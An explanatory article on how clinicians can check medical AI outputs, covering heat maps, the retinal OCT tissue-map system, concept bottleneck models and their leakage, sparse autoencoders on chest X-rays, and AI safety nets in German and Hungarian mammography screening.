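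Heart function is a milder case. Software can estimate from an electrocardiogram whether a heart pumps weakly. A cardiologist can read the rhythm from the tracing, but not the ejection fraction. But she can order an ultrasound, which is harmless and shows the pumping directly, so she may know within days whether a flag was right. Patients without a flag usually get no ultrasound, so the cases the software misses stay hidden.

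Being narrow is therefore not the same as being easy to check. Software that outlines 100 kinds of finding on a chest X-ray is much broader than a risk score, but a radiologist can still check each outline by looking at it.

### Can an explanation make up for missing evidence?

When a clinician cannot see the evidence for an output, developers often add an explanation after training the model. For images, this is usually a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each part of the image by how strongly it influenced the output.

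A heat map helps most when the clinician already knows where the colour should be. In an example from *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, a network detects left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. The map should highlight the QRS complex, the sharp spike on the tracing where the fault shows. Weak pumping has no such agreed signature, and a risk score for a normal mammogram has no lesion to highlight. Even with a lesion, Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the map shows clinicians where to look but not what to see there. A red patch over a mass doesn't help them decide whether its margin is indistinct or spiculated.

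The colours may not reflect what the network learned, either. In one experiment that Grote describes, heat maps for a trained network often looked the same as heat maps for an untrained one with random settings. Other researchers later repeated the test on medical images. According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a little noise in an electrocardiogram can also shift the highlighted area a long way without changing the prediction.

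Heat maps are better at exposing bad models than at helping a clinician check the output for a single patient. They have shown that networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on features outside the lungs, such as the marker of a portable X-ray machine, which staff tend to use for sicker patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples and pen marks among the features these maps highlight. For a single patient, though, a model can use the right part of the image and still give the wrong answer. It can also reach the right answer using the wrong part, which may lead the clinician to reject a correct output.

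In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) examined how failures of current explanation methods can cause problems in decisions about individual patients. They warned against requiring explainability for AI in clinical use and recommended rigorous validation, inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, as a more direct way to reach the same goals. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) also oppose such a requirement in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) have since answered the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

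The critique is persuasive about heat maps, but it doesn't apply to everything software can display next to an answer. The outline of a heart chamber, for example, is part of the ejection fraction calculation rather than an explanation of how the network works, so if the outline is wrong, the ejection fraction is wrong too.

### Is it enough that a tool works?

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that proof of reliability matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and he would evaluate AI the way drugs are evaluated, preferably in randomised trials. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because any loss of accuracy harms patients.

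The error formula partly supports him. If clinicians wrongly overrule 3% of correct outputs, a tool with an error rate below about 2.9% is more accurate alone than with a clinician who catches all its mistakes. Also, only large follow-up studies can really check a five-year risk score.

But a tool's error rate can change from one hospital to the next. Grote argues that the results of drug trials carry over to new settings more easily than those of AI trials, because a different camera, patient population or way of labelling data can make a model less accurate. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Those failures were obvious. If a tool's error rate rose from 2% to 8% at a new hospital and everyone deferred to it, the staff might not notice for a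 long time. If they could check its output by eye, they would soon notice that they disagreed with it more often.

Grote prefers interpretability by design, in which developers build medical knowledge into the model from the start. His main example is IAIA-BL, the mammography system that scores margins first. He expects such models to perform more consistently in new settings and to make it easier for clinicians to compare the model's reasons with their own. But he acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that IAIA-BL's approach reduces diagnostic errors, and he cites research in which people struggled to notice faults even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

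In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue against London that accuracy helps patients only if clinicians act on it. People often reject an algorithm they find opaque, even after seeing it perform well. A less accurate tool that doctors understand and use could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. This is a fair point about adoption, but it doesn't show that understanding a tool helps anyone catch its mistakes.

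Hatherley and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't always the priority, citing interviews in which some pathologists wanted AI only to draw their attention to suspicious regions. One said that the tool "doesn't have to be very accurate" because you can just look at the region. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that such users may care more about the model's reasons for choosing a region, but this pathologist's remark is better explained by how easy the output is to check. She can tolerate a high error rate because she expects to see the errors herself, and she doesn't ask how the tool chose the region.

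## Can a model be made to show its intermediate findings, and what does that cost?

If a developer wants software to make a diagnosis rather than only mark a region, and still give the clinician something to check, the model has to include the intermediate findings. The AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London developed an early medical system of this kind.

### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

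*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to image the retina in three dimensions. Clinicians use these scans to decide how urgently a patient needs treatment. The system works in two steps. A segmentation network first maps the tissue by assigning each point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which include healthy layers, signs of disease and imaging artefacts. A classification network then uses only this map to estimate the probability of several diseases and suggest one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

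Each network had its own training data. For the segmentation network, people outlined the tissues by hand in 877 scans, but only in about three of each scan's 128 slices. The classification network learned from the maps of 14,884 scans, each paired with a diagnosis and the best referral decision.

The test covered 997 other patients. De Fauw and colleagues took the correct referral from each patient's later records, which neither the system nor the human experts had. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same patients in two separate sessions, one with the scan alone and one with the scan, a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes.

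The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5% of patients. Given only the scan, the two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, which was not significantly different from the system, and the other six did significantly worse. With the extra information, five of the eight specialists did about as well as the system. The system never suggested observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

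To find out whether the map reduced accuracy, the team trained another network to go directly from the scan to the referral. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so the map made no difference to accuracy on these patients.

The map makes it easier to locate a fault. A clinician who disagrees with an urgent referral can check the map against the scan. If the map shows fluid where the scan shows none, the segmentation network made the error. If the map is right, the error comes from the classification network, or from something the map cannot represent. She doesn't have time to compare all 128 slices with the map, but the system runs five versions of the segmentation network, and a viewer lets her switch between their maps. The maps differ only where the image is ambiguous, so she can start with those places.

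De Fauw and colleagues then tried the system on 116 patients whose scans came from another manufacturer's scanner, and the error rate rose to 46.6%. They could see why from the maps, in which the segmentation network had labelled unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of the retina. The network's five versions also disagreed strongly. The team had people outline tissues in 152 scans from the new scanner, retrained the segmentation network, and left the classification network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients, though the sample is too small to distinguish this from the 5.5% on the original scanner.

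The two-step design did not stop the system from failing on a new scanner, but it made the failure visible and easy to repair. The team needed no new referral decisions. An end-to-end network would presumably have needed new scans with confirmed decisions, and the original training had used almost 15,000 of those.

The system is now eight years old. Its test used data from past patients at one hospital's sites, and De Fauw and colleagues named a randomised trial as the next step. Machine-learning researchers soon generalised the design to any diagnosis with a list of named findings.

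### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) cites the retinal system as one of several special-purpose forerunners. A concept bottleneck model predicts named findings *c* from an input *x*, then predicts a diagnosis *y* from those findings alone. To build one, a developer resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one number per finding, and trains those numbers to match clinicians' labels.

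The training has to serve two goals, which the developer can combine into one quantity to minimise, called the joint loss:

L(*y*) + λ · ΣL(*c*)

L(*y*) measures how far the predicted diagnosis is from the true one. ΣL(*c*) adds up the errors on the individual findings, and λ sets how much those errors count. If λ is zero, the model is an ordinary end-to-end model whose middle layer can contain any values that help predict the diagnosis. The higher λ is, the more closely those values have to match the findings.

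Koh and colleagues compared three training orders:

- In independent training, one part of the model learns to predict findings from images, while another learns to predict the diagnosis from the clinicians' true findings. The developer connects them afterwards.
- In sequential training, the image part learns first. The diagnosis part then learns from the findings that the image part predicts, including its mistakes.
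- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the joint loss.

The models were tested on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.44 grades for an ordinary network and for independent training, and 0.42 for sequential and joint training. Sequential training matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data.

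But knee arthritis is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues also tried to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for the other two training orders.

### Correcting a finding

Because the diagnosis depends only on the findings, a clinician can correct a finding and let the model recompute the diagnosis. Take an invented knee model that scores three findings from 0 to 3:

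grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.1 × hardened bone

One patient's scores are 1, 3 and 1. The model computes 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.8, which rounds to grade 2. The radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact in the image, so she changes the 3 to a 0. The result drops to 0.6, which rounds to grade 1. She didn't need to know how the network had detected a bone spur, or to recalculate the grade herself.

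Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the real knee X-rays by replacing the model's predicted findings with the labels in the dataset. Replacing two of the ten findings reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 grades. Most of these labels came from a single radiologist, so one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. But no radiologist took part, and Koh and colleagues say only careful studies with people could confirm this. The simulation also assumes that somebody notices which findings are wrong.

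The best training order depends on how much correcting clinicians will do. Independent training gave the lowest error when all ten findings were replaced, because its diagnosis part had learned from true findings, but it did slightly worse than the other two when none were replaced. The form of the final calculation also affects how much corrections help. Koh and colleagues mostly used a small network to get from the findings to the grade. When they used a simple weighted sum, like the one in the invented example, the model was about as accurate before any corrections but gained less from them. They could not explain why.

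### When a correct finding makes the diagnosis worse

The same invented model can show how a correction goes wrong. Suppose a bone deformity, which isn't on the list of findings, should add 0.8 to the grade. During joint training, the network can reduce its error by adding 2 to the bone spur score whenever the image shows a deformity, because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

Now take a patient who has a deformity and whose true score is 1 for each of the three findings. The model outputs 1, 3 and 1, which gives the correct result of 1.8. The radiologist correctly sees that the bone spurs are mild and changes their score from 3 to 1, but the result then drops to 1.0 and the grade is wrong.

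This is called leakage, when the score for a finding carries other information that helps predict the diagnosis. The scores in this example are the same as those of the patient with the artefact, so the radiologist cannot tell from them whether her correction will help.

The clearest sign of leakage is a diagnosis that gets worse when someone inserts the true findings. In a knee model that Koh and colleagues trained jointly with λ set to only 0.01, replacing the predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased the error. They attributed this to scores that did not match the true findings well, which is consistent with leakage but doesn't show what else the scores contained. Another test is to train a simple model on the clinicians' own findings. If the bottleneck model predicts the diagnosis better than the simple model does, its scores probably contain more than the findings.

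A correction can also improve the diagnosis for reasons that make little clinical sense. *Concept-induced Graph Perception Model for Interpretable Diagnosis*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, describes a model that wrongly classifies a harmless mole as melanoma. When the researchers increase the weight of one finding, "atypical pigment network", the model gives the correct diagnosis. But this finding comes from a checklist for malignancy, so a dermatologist would expect the increase to make melanoma more likely. There may be a sensible explanation, since the weight represents the finding's importance rather than its presence, but a dermatologist could hardly have guessed whether to raise or lower it.

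Independent training largely avoids the problem, since the part that reads the image is never trained on the diagnosis. But it made more errors than joint training on the bird photographs.

### Missing findings, scarce labels and errors that add up

If deformity is not on the list and nothing leaks, the invented model gives the second patient 1.0 instead of 1.8, and correcting the listed findings cannot fix that. A diagnosis that stays wrong after an expert has corrected everything on the list is therefore evidence of a missing finding. De Fauw and colleagues warned of a similar limit in their tissue map, which has only one label per point and may lack the information needed to diagnose other diseases, such as glaucoma.

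A developer can make up for an incomplete list of findings by adding a direct connection from the image to the diagnosis. But Koh and colleagues point out that this connection may also carry information about bone spurs, so when a radiologist deletes a bone spur from the list, it can still influence the grade.

Somebody also has to label the findings. When labels are too scarce, developers drop findings or train on very few images. SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs, has expert labels for 48 findings, but researchers commonly use only the 22 that appear in at least 50 images. One of Zhao and colleagues' datasets had just 254 breast ultrasound images. When they trained their model on skin findings labelled by another AI model instead of dermatologists, its diagnostic accuracy dropped only from 79.9% to 79.2%. That could make labelling much cheaper. However, a dermatologist can only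 correct a finding sensibly if the model uses the label the same way she does, and diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure whether it does.

If the extra labels mean a model needs only a quarter as many X-rays, as on the knee task, it may be cheaper to have radiologists label findings in images they are already reading than to collect new images.

Finally, errors can add up from one step to the next. If a diagnosis requires three steps, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time (0.95³). With ten such steps, all are right only 60% of the time. Experimenters can detect this problem by replacing an early step's output with the correct answer and checking whether the diagnosis improves greatly, as it did with the knee X-rays. The retinal system's failure on the new scanner is an extreme case, in which faulty maps ruined the referrals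 even though the classification network was sound.

The calculation often underestimates accuracy, because a diagnosis rarely depends on every finding being right. If the diagnosis part is trained on predicted findings, it can also learn to give less weight to unreliable ones. The retinal system's two steps together were as accurate as a single network. Visible steps also give a clinician more chances to catch errors (the share *d* in the earlier formula). If she corrected 70% of the errors at each of the three steps and never overruled a correct output, all three steps would be right 96% of the time.

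### Does a bottleneck make the diagnosis less accurate?

The most direct way to measure how much accuracy a bottleneck loses is to train the same model with and without it. *MICA* (Bie, Luo and Chen, 2024) did this on three sets of skin images. The bottleneck reduced accuracy from 83.9% to 82.2%, from 98.7% to 96.0% and from 75.6% to 74.3%. These differences are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model, so their size is uncertain, but accuracy fell on all three sets.

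More recent systems are designed to avoid this loss. Khan, Khan and Mahapatra (2026), in *MedCORE*, built a model that uses five criteria for each type of image. For breast ultrasound, these include the shape and margin of a lesion. They compared it with an ordinary bottleneck model and with BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on biomedical images and text, which they trained further to diagnose directly from the image. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

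| Model | Skin lesions | Breast ultrasound | Diabetic eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, end-to-end | 87.0% | 94.2% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 85.5% | 92.4% | 79.5% |
| MedCORE | 89.2% | 96.1% | 84.3% |

As in the experiments by Bie and colleagues, the ordinary bottleneck model did slightly worse than the end-to-end model. MedCORE did better than both, but it represents each criterion by a long list of numbers instead of a single score, so it is not a strict bottleneck and has much more room for leakage.

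Khan and colleagues also trained MedCORE without clinicians' labels for the findings, instead matching each criterion to a written description, such as an irregular, asymmetric border with notching. As they describe the method, it matches the border criterion to the same phrase for every image, whatever the border looks like. This can teach the model which numbers are about borders, but not whether a particular border is irregular. MedCORE displays a heat map and a reliability score for each criterion, so a dermatologist can see where the model found evidence about the border, but she has no named finding to confirm or correct. Khan and colleagues plan to add criteria validated by experts.

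*DCG-Net* (Dagnaw, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did train its model on labelled findings. The model sorts skin photographs into benign, malignant and non-tumour conditions using 22 findings from SkinCon, and classifies white blood cells by features such as size. It was right for 83.4% of the skin photographs and 99.8% of the blood cells, compared with 78.4% and 98.9% for an ordinary bottleneck model. The comparison didn't include an end-to-end model, so these results don't show whether the bottleneck reduced accuracy.

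DCG-Net also lets related findings influence each other before it computes the diagnosis, since redness and scaling, for instance, often occur together. Dagnaw and colleagues report that 92% of the findings were correct, but they measured this before this step. The diagnosis uses the adjusted numbers, and nobody checked whether those still match the labels.

Neither these two papers nor the one by Zhao and colleagues reports a test in which clinicians used the model, so whether these models help doctors catch errors is still untested.

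Showing intermediate findings lowered accuracy in some cases but not others. A bottleneck did not reduce accuracy when its intermediate result was as detailed as a tissue map, or when the findings largely determined the answer, as with knee arthritis. It lowered accuracy by roughly one to three percentage points on skin images, and the strictest training orders lowered it by about six or seven on the bird photographs. MedCORE avoided the loss by letting through more than the named findings, which may make the tool harder to check.

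All these figures also come from images that resemble the training data. Koh and colleagues also tested the models on images where each bird species appeared against a different kind of background than in training. The ordinary network was wrong 63% of the time and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. This gives some support to Grote, who expects models with built-in medical knowledge to perform more consistently in new hospitals, although the bottleneck models still got about half the answers wrong and the experiment was deliberately artificial.

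### Reading the findings out of a finished model

A developer could also leave an accurate end-to-end model unchanged and try to read the findings out of it afterwards. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the findings may be less reliable. Koh and colleagues tried a simple version of this on their ordinary knee network, predicting each finding from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for findings from the bottleneck models. Even an accurate readout wouldn't let a radiologist make corrections, because it is unclear how to change the internal numbers for one finding without affecting others.

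A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a trained model's internal numbers into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one image. It does not need a predefined list of findings. It is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from the new ones while keeping the new ones small. Researchers hope that each entry in the new list, called a unit, will respond to one recognisable thing.

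In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied this method to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. Their autoencoder converted 512 internal numbers into 8,192 units, about 30% of which were never active. To name a unit, they used MedGemma, a medical image-and-text model, to describe what the X-rays that activated it most strongly had in common. Then they tested whether MedGemma could use the description to pick out other images that activated the unit. It was right more than 70% of the time for 21 distinct descriptions, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two descriptions of MedCLIP's original numbers passed 70%.

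MedGemma wrote and tested these descriptions, and Renzulli and colleagues acknowledge that medical experts still need to validate them. Many of the descriptions also combine several findings. One describes a collapsed right lung together with air under the skin and several tubes or lines. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so this unit may respond partly to the treatment, and a radiologist who saw only the label "collapsed lung" would not know of this possibility.

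Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LanIC*, used the units to make the prediction itself. They trained 100 transcoders, which work like sparse autoencoders but predict one set of internal numbers from another. They then selected about 5,000 patterns from the resulting 1.5 million units. The prediction for each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, comes from a weighted sum of 20 to 50 patterns. The result resembles a bottleneck model, except that the developers discovered the findings afterwards.

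It is unclear how this affects accuracy. The original classifier was right 88% of the time on average, but Tang and colleagues describe the new version only as "competitive", without a figure. A more serious problem is that the transcoders received the radiologist's report as well as the X-ray, including the "Impression" section that the diagnostic labels came from. Some patterns may therefore reflect what a radiologist had already concluded, and a new X-ray has no report yet. The patterns have no names so far, but Tang and colleagues plan to have a language model describe them and radiologists assess the explanations for 100 cases.

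For now, these methods look more useful to developers than to a clinician with a patient. About 500 of the 5,000 patterns correspond to imaging artefacts and another 400 to medical devices. Nobody would put most of these on a list of findings for a bottleneck model, but a developer would want to know if a diagnosis depended on them, because the software could then fail at a hospital with different equipment.

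## How well do tools that look for missed disease work?

Making a model show its findings is one answer to software that nobody can follow. Another is to leave the model opaque and give it a job in which its mistakes do less harm. A safety net is a tool that runs after a clinician has read a case as normal, and flags the cases in which she may have missed something. In breast screening it works like this:

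1. A radiologist reads the mammogram without help and judges it normal.
2. The software scores how suspicious the mammogram looks.
3. If the score is above the operating point, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked.
4. The radiologist, or a colleague, looks again and decides whether to change the verdict.

The safety net only has to pick out the scans read as normal that need a second look. This is a smaller task than deciding whether each woman, healthy or ill, has cancer. If the tool misses a cancer, the woman is in the same position as she would have been without it. If it gives a false alert, the radiologist usually only has to look again, and can check the marked area by eye.

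The tool can add false alarms, but it also cannot cause a cancer that a radiologist has spotted to be dismissed, because any mammogram she finds suspicious goes forward whatever the software's score. That protection depends on her finalizing her reading before she sees the software's output, and on her reading as carefully as she did before. If she expects the software to catch her mistakes, she may search less thoroughly, and some of the cancers it catches would then be ones she used to find herself.

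### How much is left to find?

A tool that looks for missed cancers runs after radiologists have already found most of them, so few remain in the readings it checks. Consider again 10,000 screened women, 60 of whom have cancer. If radiologists recall 500 women, including 50 of the 60, the remaining 9,500 normal readings include 10 cancers, or about one in 950. A tool that flags half of these cancers with a specificity of 95% would raise 5 correct alerts and about 475 false ones, so radiologists would review about 96 alerts for each cancer found. If a higher threshold raised the specificity to 99% but missed one of those five cancers, radiologists would review about 99 alerts to find four cancers, or about 25 for each.

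The cancers that radiologists don't find are also harder for software to find. In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024) ran commercial software on old mammograms from a Turkish screening programme. It flagged 57 of the 68 cancers that radiologists had found (84%), but only 15 of 29 interval cancers and 4 of 8 cancers that came to light within a month of a normal reading. At the same threshold, it flagged 7% of the mammograms without cancer. The software would probably be somewhat less accurate on new mammograms, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these ones.

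Many interval cancers leave no sign that radiologists can see on the earlier mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Even in retrospect, radiologists saw signs of cancer on only 37 of the earlier mammograms (31%). A tool that needs a radiologist to agree with its findings can do little about the other 82.

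The software can also give a high score to a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers after screening with three-dimensional mammography. The software marked the correct site in 16 of them and a wrong site in 11. The results were worse in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covers women who had previously had breast surgery or had a marker clip left in the breast after a biopsy. Of 18 cancers that followed a normal reading, the software marked 3 correctly, marked the wrong region in 7 and gave the other 8 a low score. A radiologist who looks at a wrongly marked spot will probably see nothing there and dismiss the alert, so counting high scores as detected cancers will overestimate what the tool can do.

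### Why the first mammography software didn't help

Using machines to recheck normal readings is older than modern AI. In the 1990s, laboratories began using them to rescreen Pap smears (samples of cells from the cervix) after a person had found nothing wrong. In 1998, the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at again.

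Few hospitals used computer-aided detection (CAD) at first. Medicare raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, estimated that CAD cost over $400 million a year.

Early results from ordinary practice were discouraging. At seven American facilities that introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so the rise could easily have been due to chance.

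Lehman and colleagues had far more data, with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The result was no better when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it covers only a subgroup. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

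The main problem was the number of marks. On the most optimistic view that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. If it makes 3,000 and the radiologist correctly dismisses 99% of them, she still has 30 false marks to follow up for one extra cancer. A mark also carries little information when most mammograms have one. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 73 of 89 mammograms from women without cancer.

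That experiment also helps to explain why CAD looked promising before hospitals adopted it. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of which came from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, and recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. The extra detections could seem worth the extra recalls when a quarter of the women have cancer. Among 1,000 women, one of whom has an overlooked cancer, the same changes would add about 70 false recalls and find an average of 0.1 more cancers. Radiologists recall fewer women in real screening than they did in this test, so the true ratio would be less extreme, but the problem would remain because overlooked cancers are rare, which is also why most flags are false.

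A missing mark could also do harm. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. Although CAD was only supposed to add alarms, a radiologist who was slightly suspicious of a lesion could take the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it.

### The German study

A modern safety net avoids part of this problem because it raises fewer alerts, and only after the radiologist has committed to a reading. The largest study of one, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in the German screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

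Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either is suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, who helps decide whether to recall the patient. Radiologists could read the mammograms in ordinary software or in a viewer made by Vara, a company that employed some of the study's authors. The Vara viewer labelled more than half of all mammograms "normal" in the worklist. It also had a safety net, with its threshold set to trigger an alert for about 1.5% of mammograms.

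Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the Vara viewer, so women were not randomly assigned to the AI and control groups. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the viewer. Some radiologists read the mammograms labelled "normal" in the Vara viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the Vara viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted for suspicious cases. This shifted cancers from the AI group to the control group.

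When the researchers learned about this habit, they changed their analysis. They compared mammograms with the same label and the same pair of readers, and gave the most weight to those that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After the adjustment they were 6.7 and 5.7, which makes the rate 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). When the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the difference almost disappeared, as it should. The adjustment may still be incomplete, because radiologists could also have sorted the unlabelled cases by how worrying they looked. But if they sent the most worrying ones to their usual software, the study would understate the benefit of AI.

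The safety net's own record is easier to follow. The table covers the 260,739 women in the AI group.

| Stage | Women | Number per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 3,959 | 19.4 |
| Alert shown after a normal reading | 2,233 | 10.9 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 5.3 |
| Recalled | 541 | 2.7 |
| Cancer found | 204 | 1 |

The 1,726 women who drop out after the first row had high scores but no alert, because the radiologists using the viewer had already found their mammograms suspicious. For the rest, radiologists looked at about 11 alerts for each cancer. They typically took 99 seconds to read a mammogram above the threshold and 30 seconds to read one with no label, so 11 mammograms above the threshold take roughly 18 minutes. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, more than double the share among recalled women in general.

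This is a far better yield than anything claimed for the old CAD software. The adjusted recall rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 38.3), but the safety net can only add recalls. It added 541, or about 2 per 1,000 women, so something else must have offset them. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" label made radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. That label is a different use of AI from the safety net, with its own risks.

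### The alerts that nobody acted on

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half of those they saw. If they were right every time, they spared over a thousand women further discussion of their mammograms and, in some cases, a recall, but if 5% of the rejected alerts were correct, they dismissed a warning in 58 women with cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine how many rejected alerts were correct in a follow-up after two to three years, when interval cancers and the next round of screening will provide more evidence.

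High scores are common in healthy women. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* draws on 129,385 screening examinations at a Norwegian hospital, with 947 cancers found either at screening or before the next screen. The top 5% of scores would be about 6,470 examinations. Even if all 947 cancers were in that group, about 85% of the women in it would have had no cancer. The German threshold was much stricter, so this figure doesn't apply to the rejected alerts, but it shows why radiologists can't accept every high score.

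Even the follow-up may leave doubt about whether an alert was rightly rejected. If a woman is diagnosed with breast cancer two years after her alert was rejected, the alert may have pointed to that cancer or to a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. Someone has to compare the mark with the site of the tumour before counting the rejection as a missed opportunity.

The control group has its own set of alerts, which were never shown and could be even more useful. The software scored those mammograms too, and 3,140 were above the threshold, but no radiologist saw an alert. In the AI group, 56% of the high scores led to an alert on screen. If the same share applied in the control group, radiologists there would have read about 1,760 high-scoring mammograms as normal.

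These women are the natural comparison group for the 204 cancers. Two unaided radiologists read their mammograms, so the number of cancers they found would indicate how often the second reader catches what the first one misses. The number of interval cancers would indicate how often both miss a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues report only how many scores in this group were above the threshold, not what happened to the women, but they have published the anonymised data, so other researchers may be able to extend the comparison.

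### A second look after two readers

In Hungary, the MaMMa screening service used AI as a safety net later in the process. Two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and a third settled any disagreement. Software called Mia then checked only the cases where the final decision was "no recall". If Mia flagged a case, another experienced radiologist reviewed the mammogram with the suspicious areas marked. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. Several of these researchers worked for Mia's maker, Kheiron.

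The service started with a pilot at one site and then extended it to four. The extended pilot covered 9,112 women, including those from the first pilot. Mia flagged 1,024 of them, and the reviews led to 22 extra recalls, which found 13 extra cancers. Before routine use began in July 2022, the service raised the threshold to reduce the workload. Over the next seven months, Mia flagged 1,186 of 15,953 women, which led to 48 recalls that found 11 cancers.

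The combined totals are 2,210 flagged women, 70 recalls and 24 cancers, or about 92 reviewed cases and 2.9 recalls for each extra cancer. The 2,210 already includes the first pilot's 396 flags, and counting those twice would give 109 reviews per cancer. In the extended pilot, three radiologists read every flagged case, so each extra cancer took about 236 readings.

The number of extra cancers found fell from 1.4 per 1,000 women in the pilot to 0.7 in routine use. The stricter threshold may have caused the service to miss some cancers. But the service also cut reviewers from three per case to one, and the numbers are so small that chance could account for much of the drop.

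Ng and colleagues could work out exactly which cases an even stricter threshold would have flagged, because radiologists had already reviewed all of them. That threshold would have found 21 of the 24 cancers with 731 flags. The other reviews, about 1,480 or two thirds of the total, yielded only three more cancers. Whether those three are worth the extra reviews depends on how many radiologists a service has and what else they could do with the time.

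### Why 11 alerts in one country and 92 in the other?

The table compares the safety nets in the two countries. The last column uses the simulated threshold.

| | Germany | Hungary | Hungary, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the alert comes | After one reader's normal reading | After the final "no recall" decision | After the final "no recall" decision |
| Women screened | 260,739 | 25,065 | 25,065 |
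| Alerts reviewed | 2,233 (0.9%) | 2,210 (8.8%) | 731 (2.9%) |
| Cancers found | 204 | 24 | 21 |
| Alerts per cancer | 11 | 92 | 35 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The threshold explains much of the difference. The Hungarian service reviewed nearly ten times as many alerts per woman screened, and most of the extra alerts were false. With the stricter threshold, alerts per cancer drop from 92 to 35.

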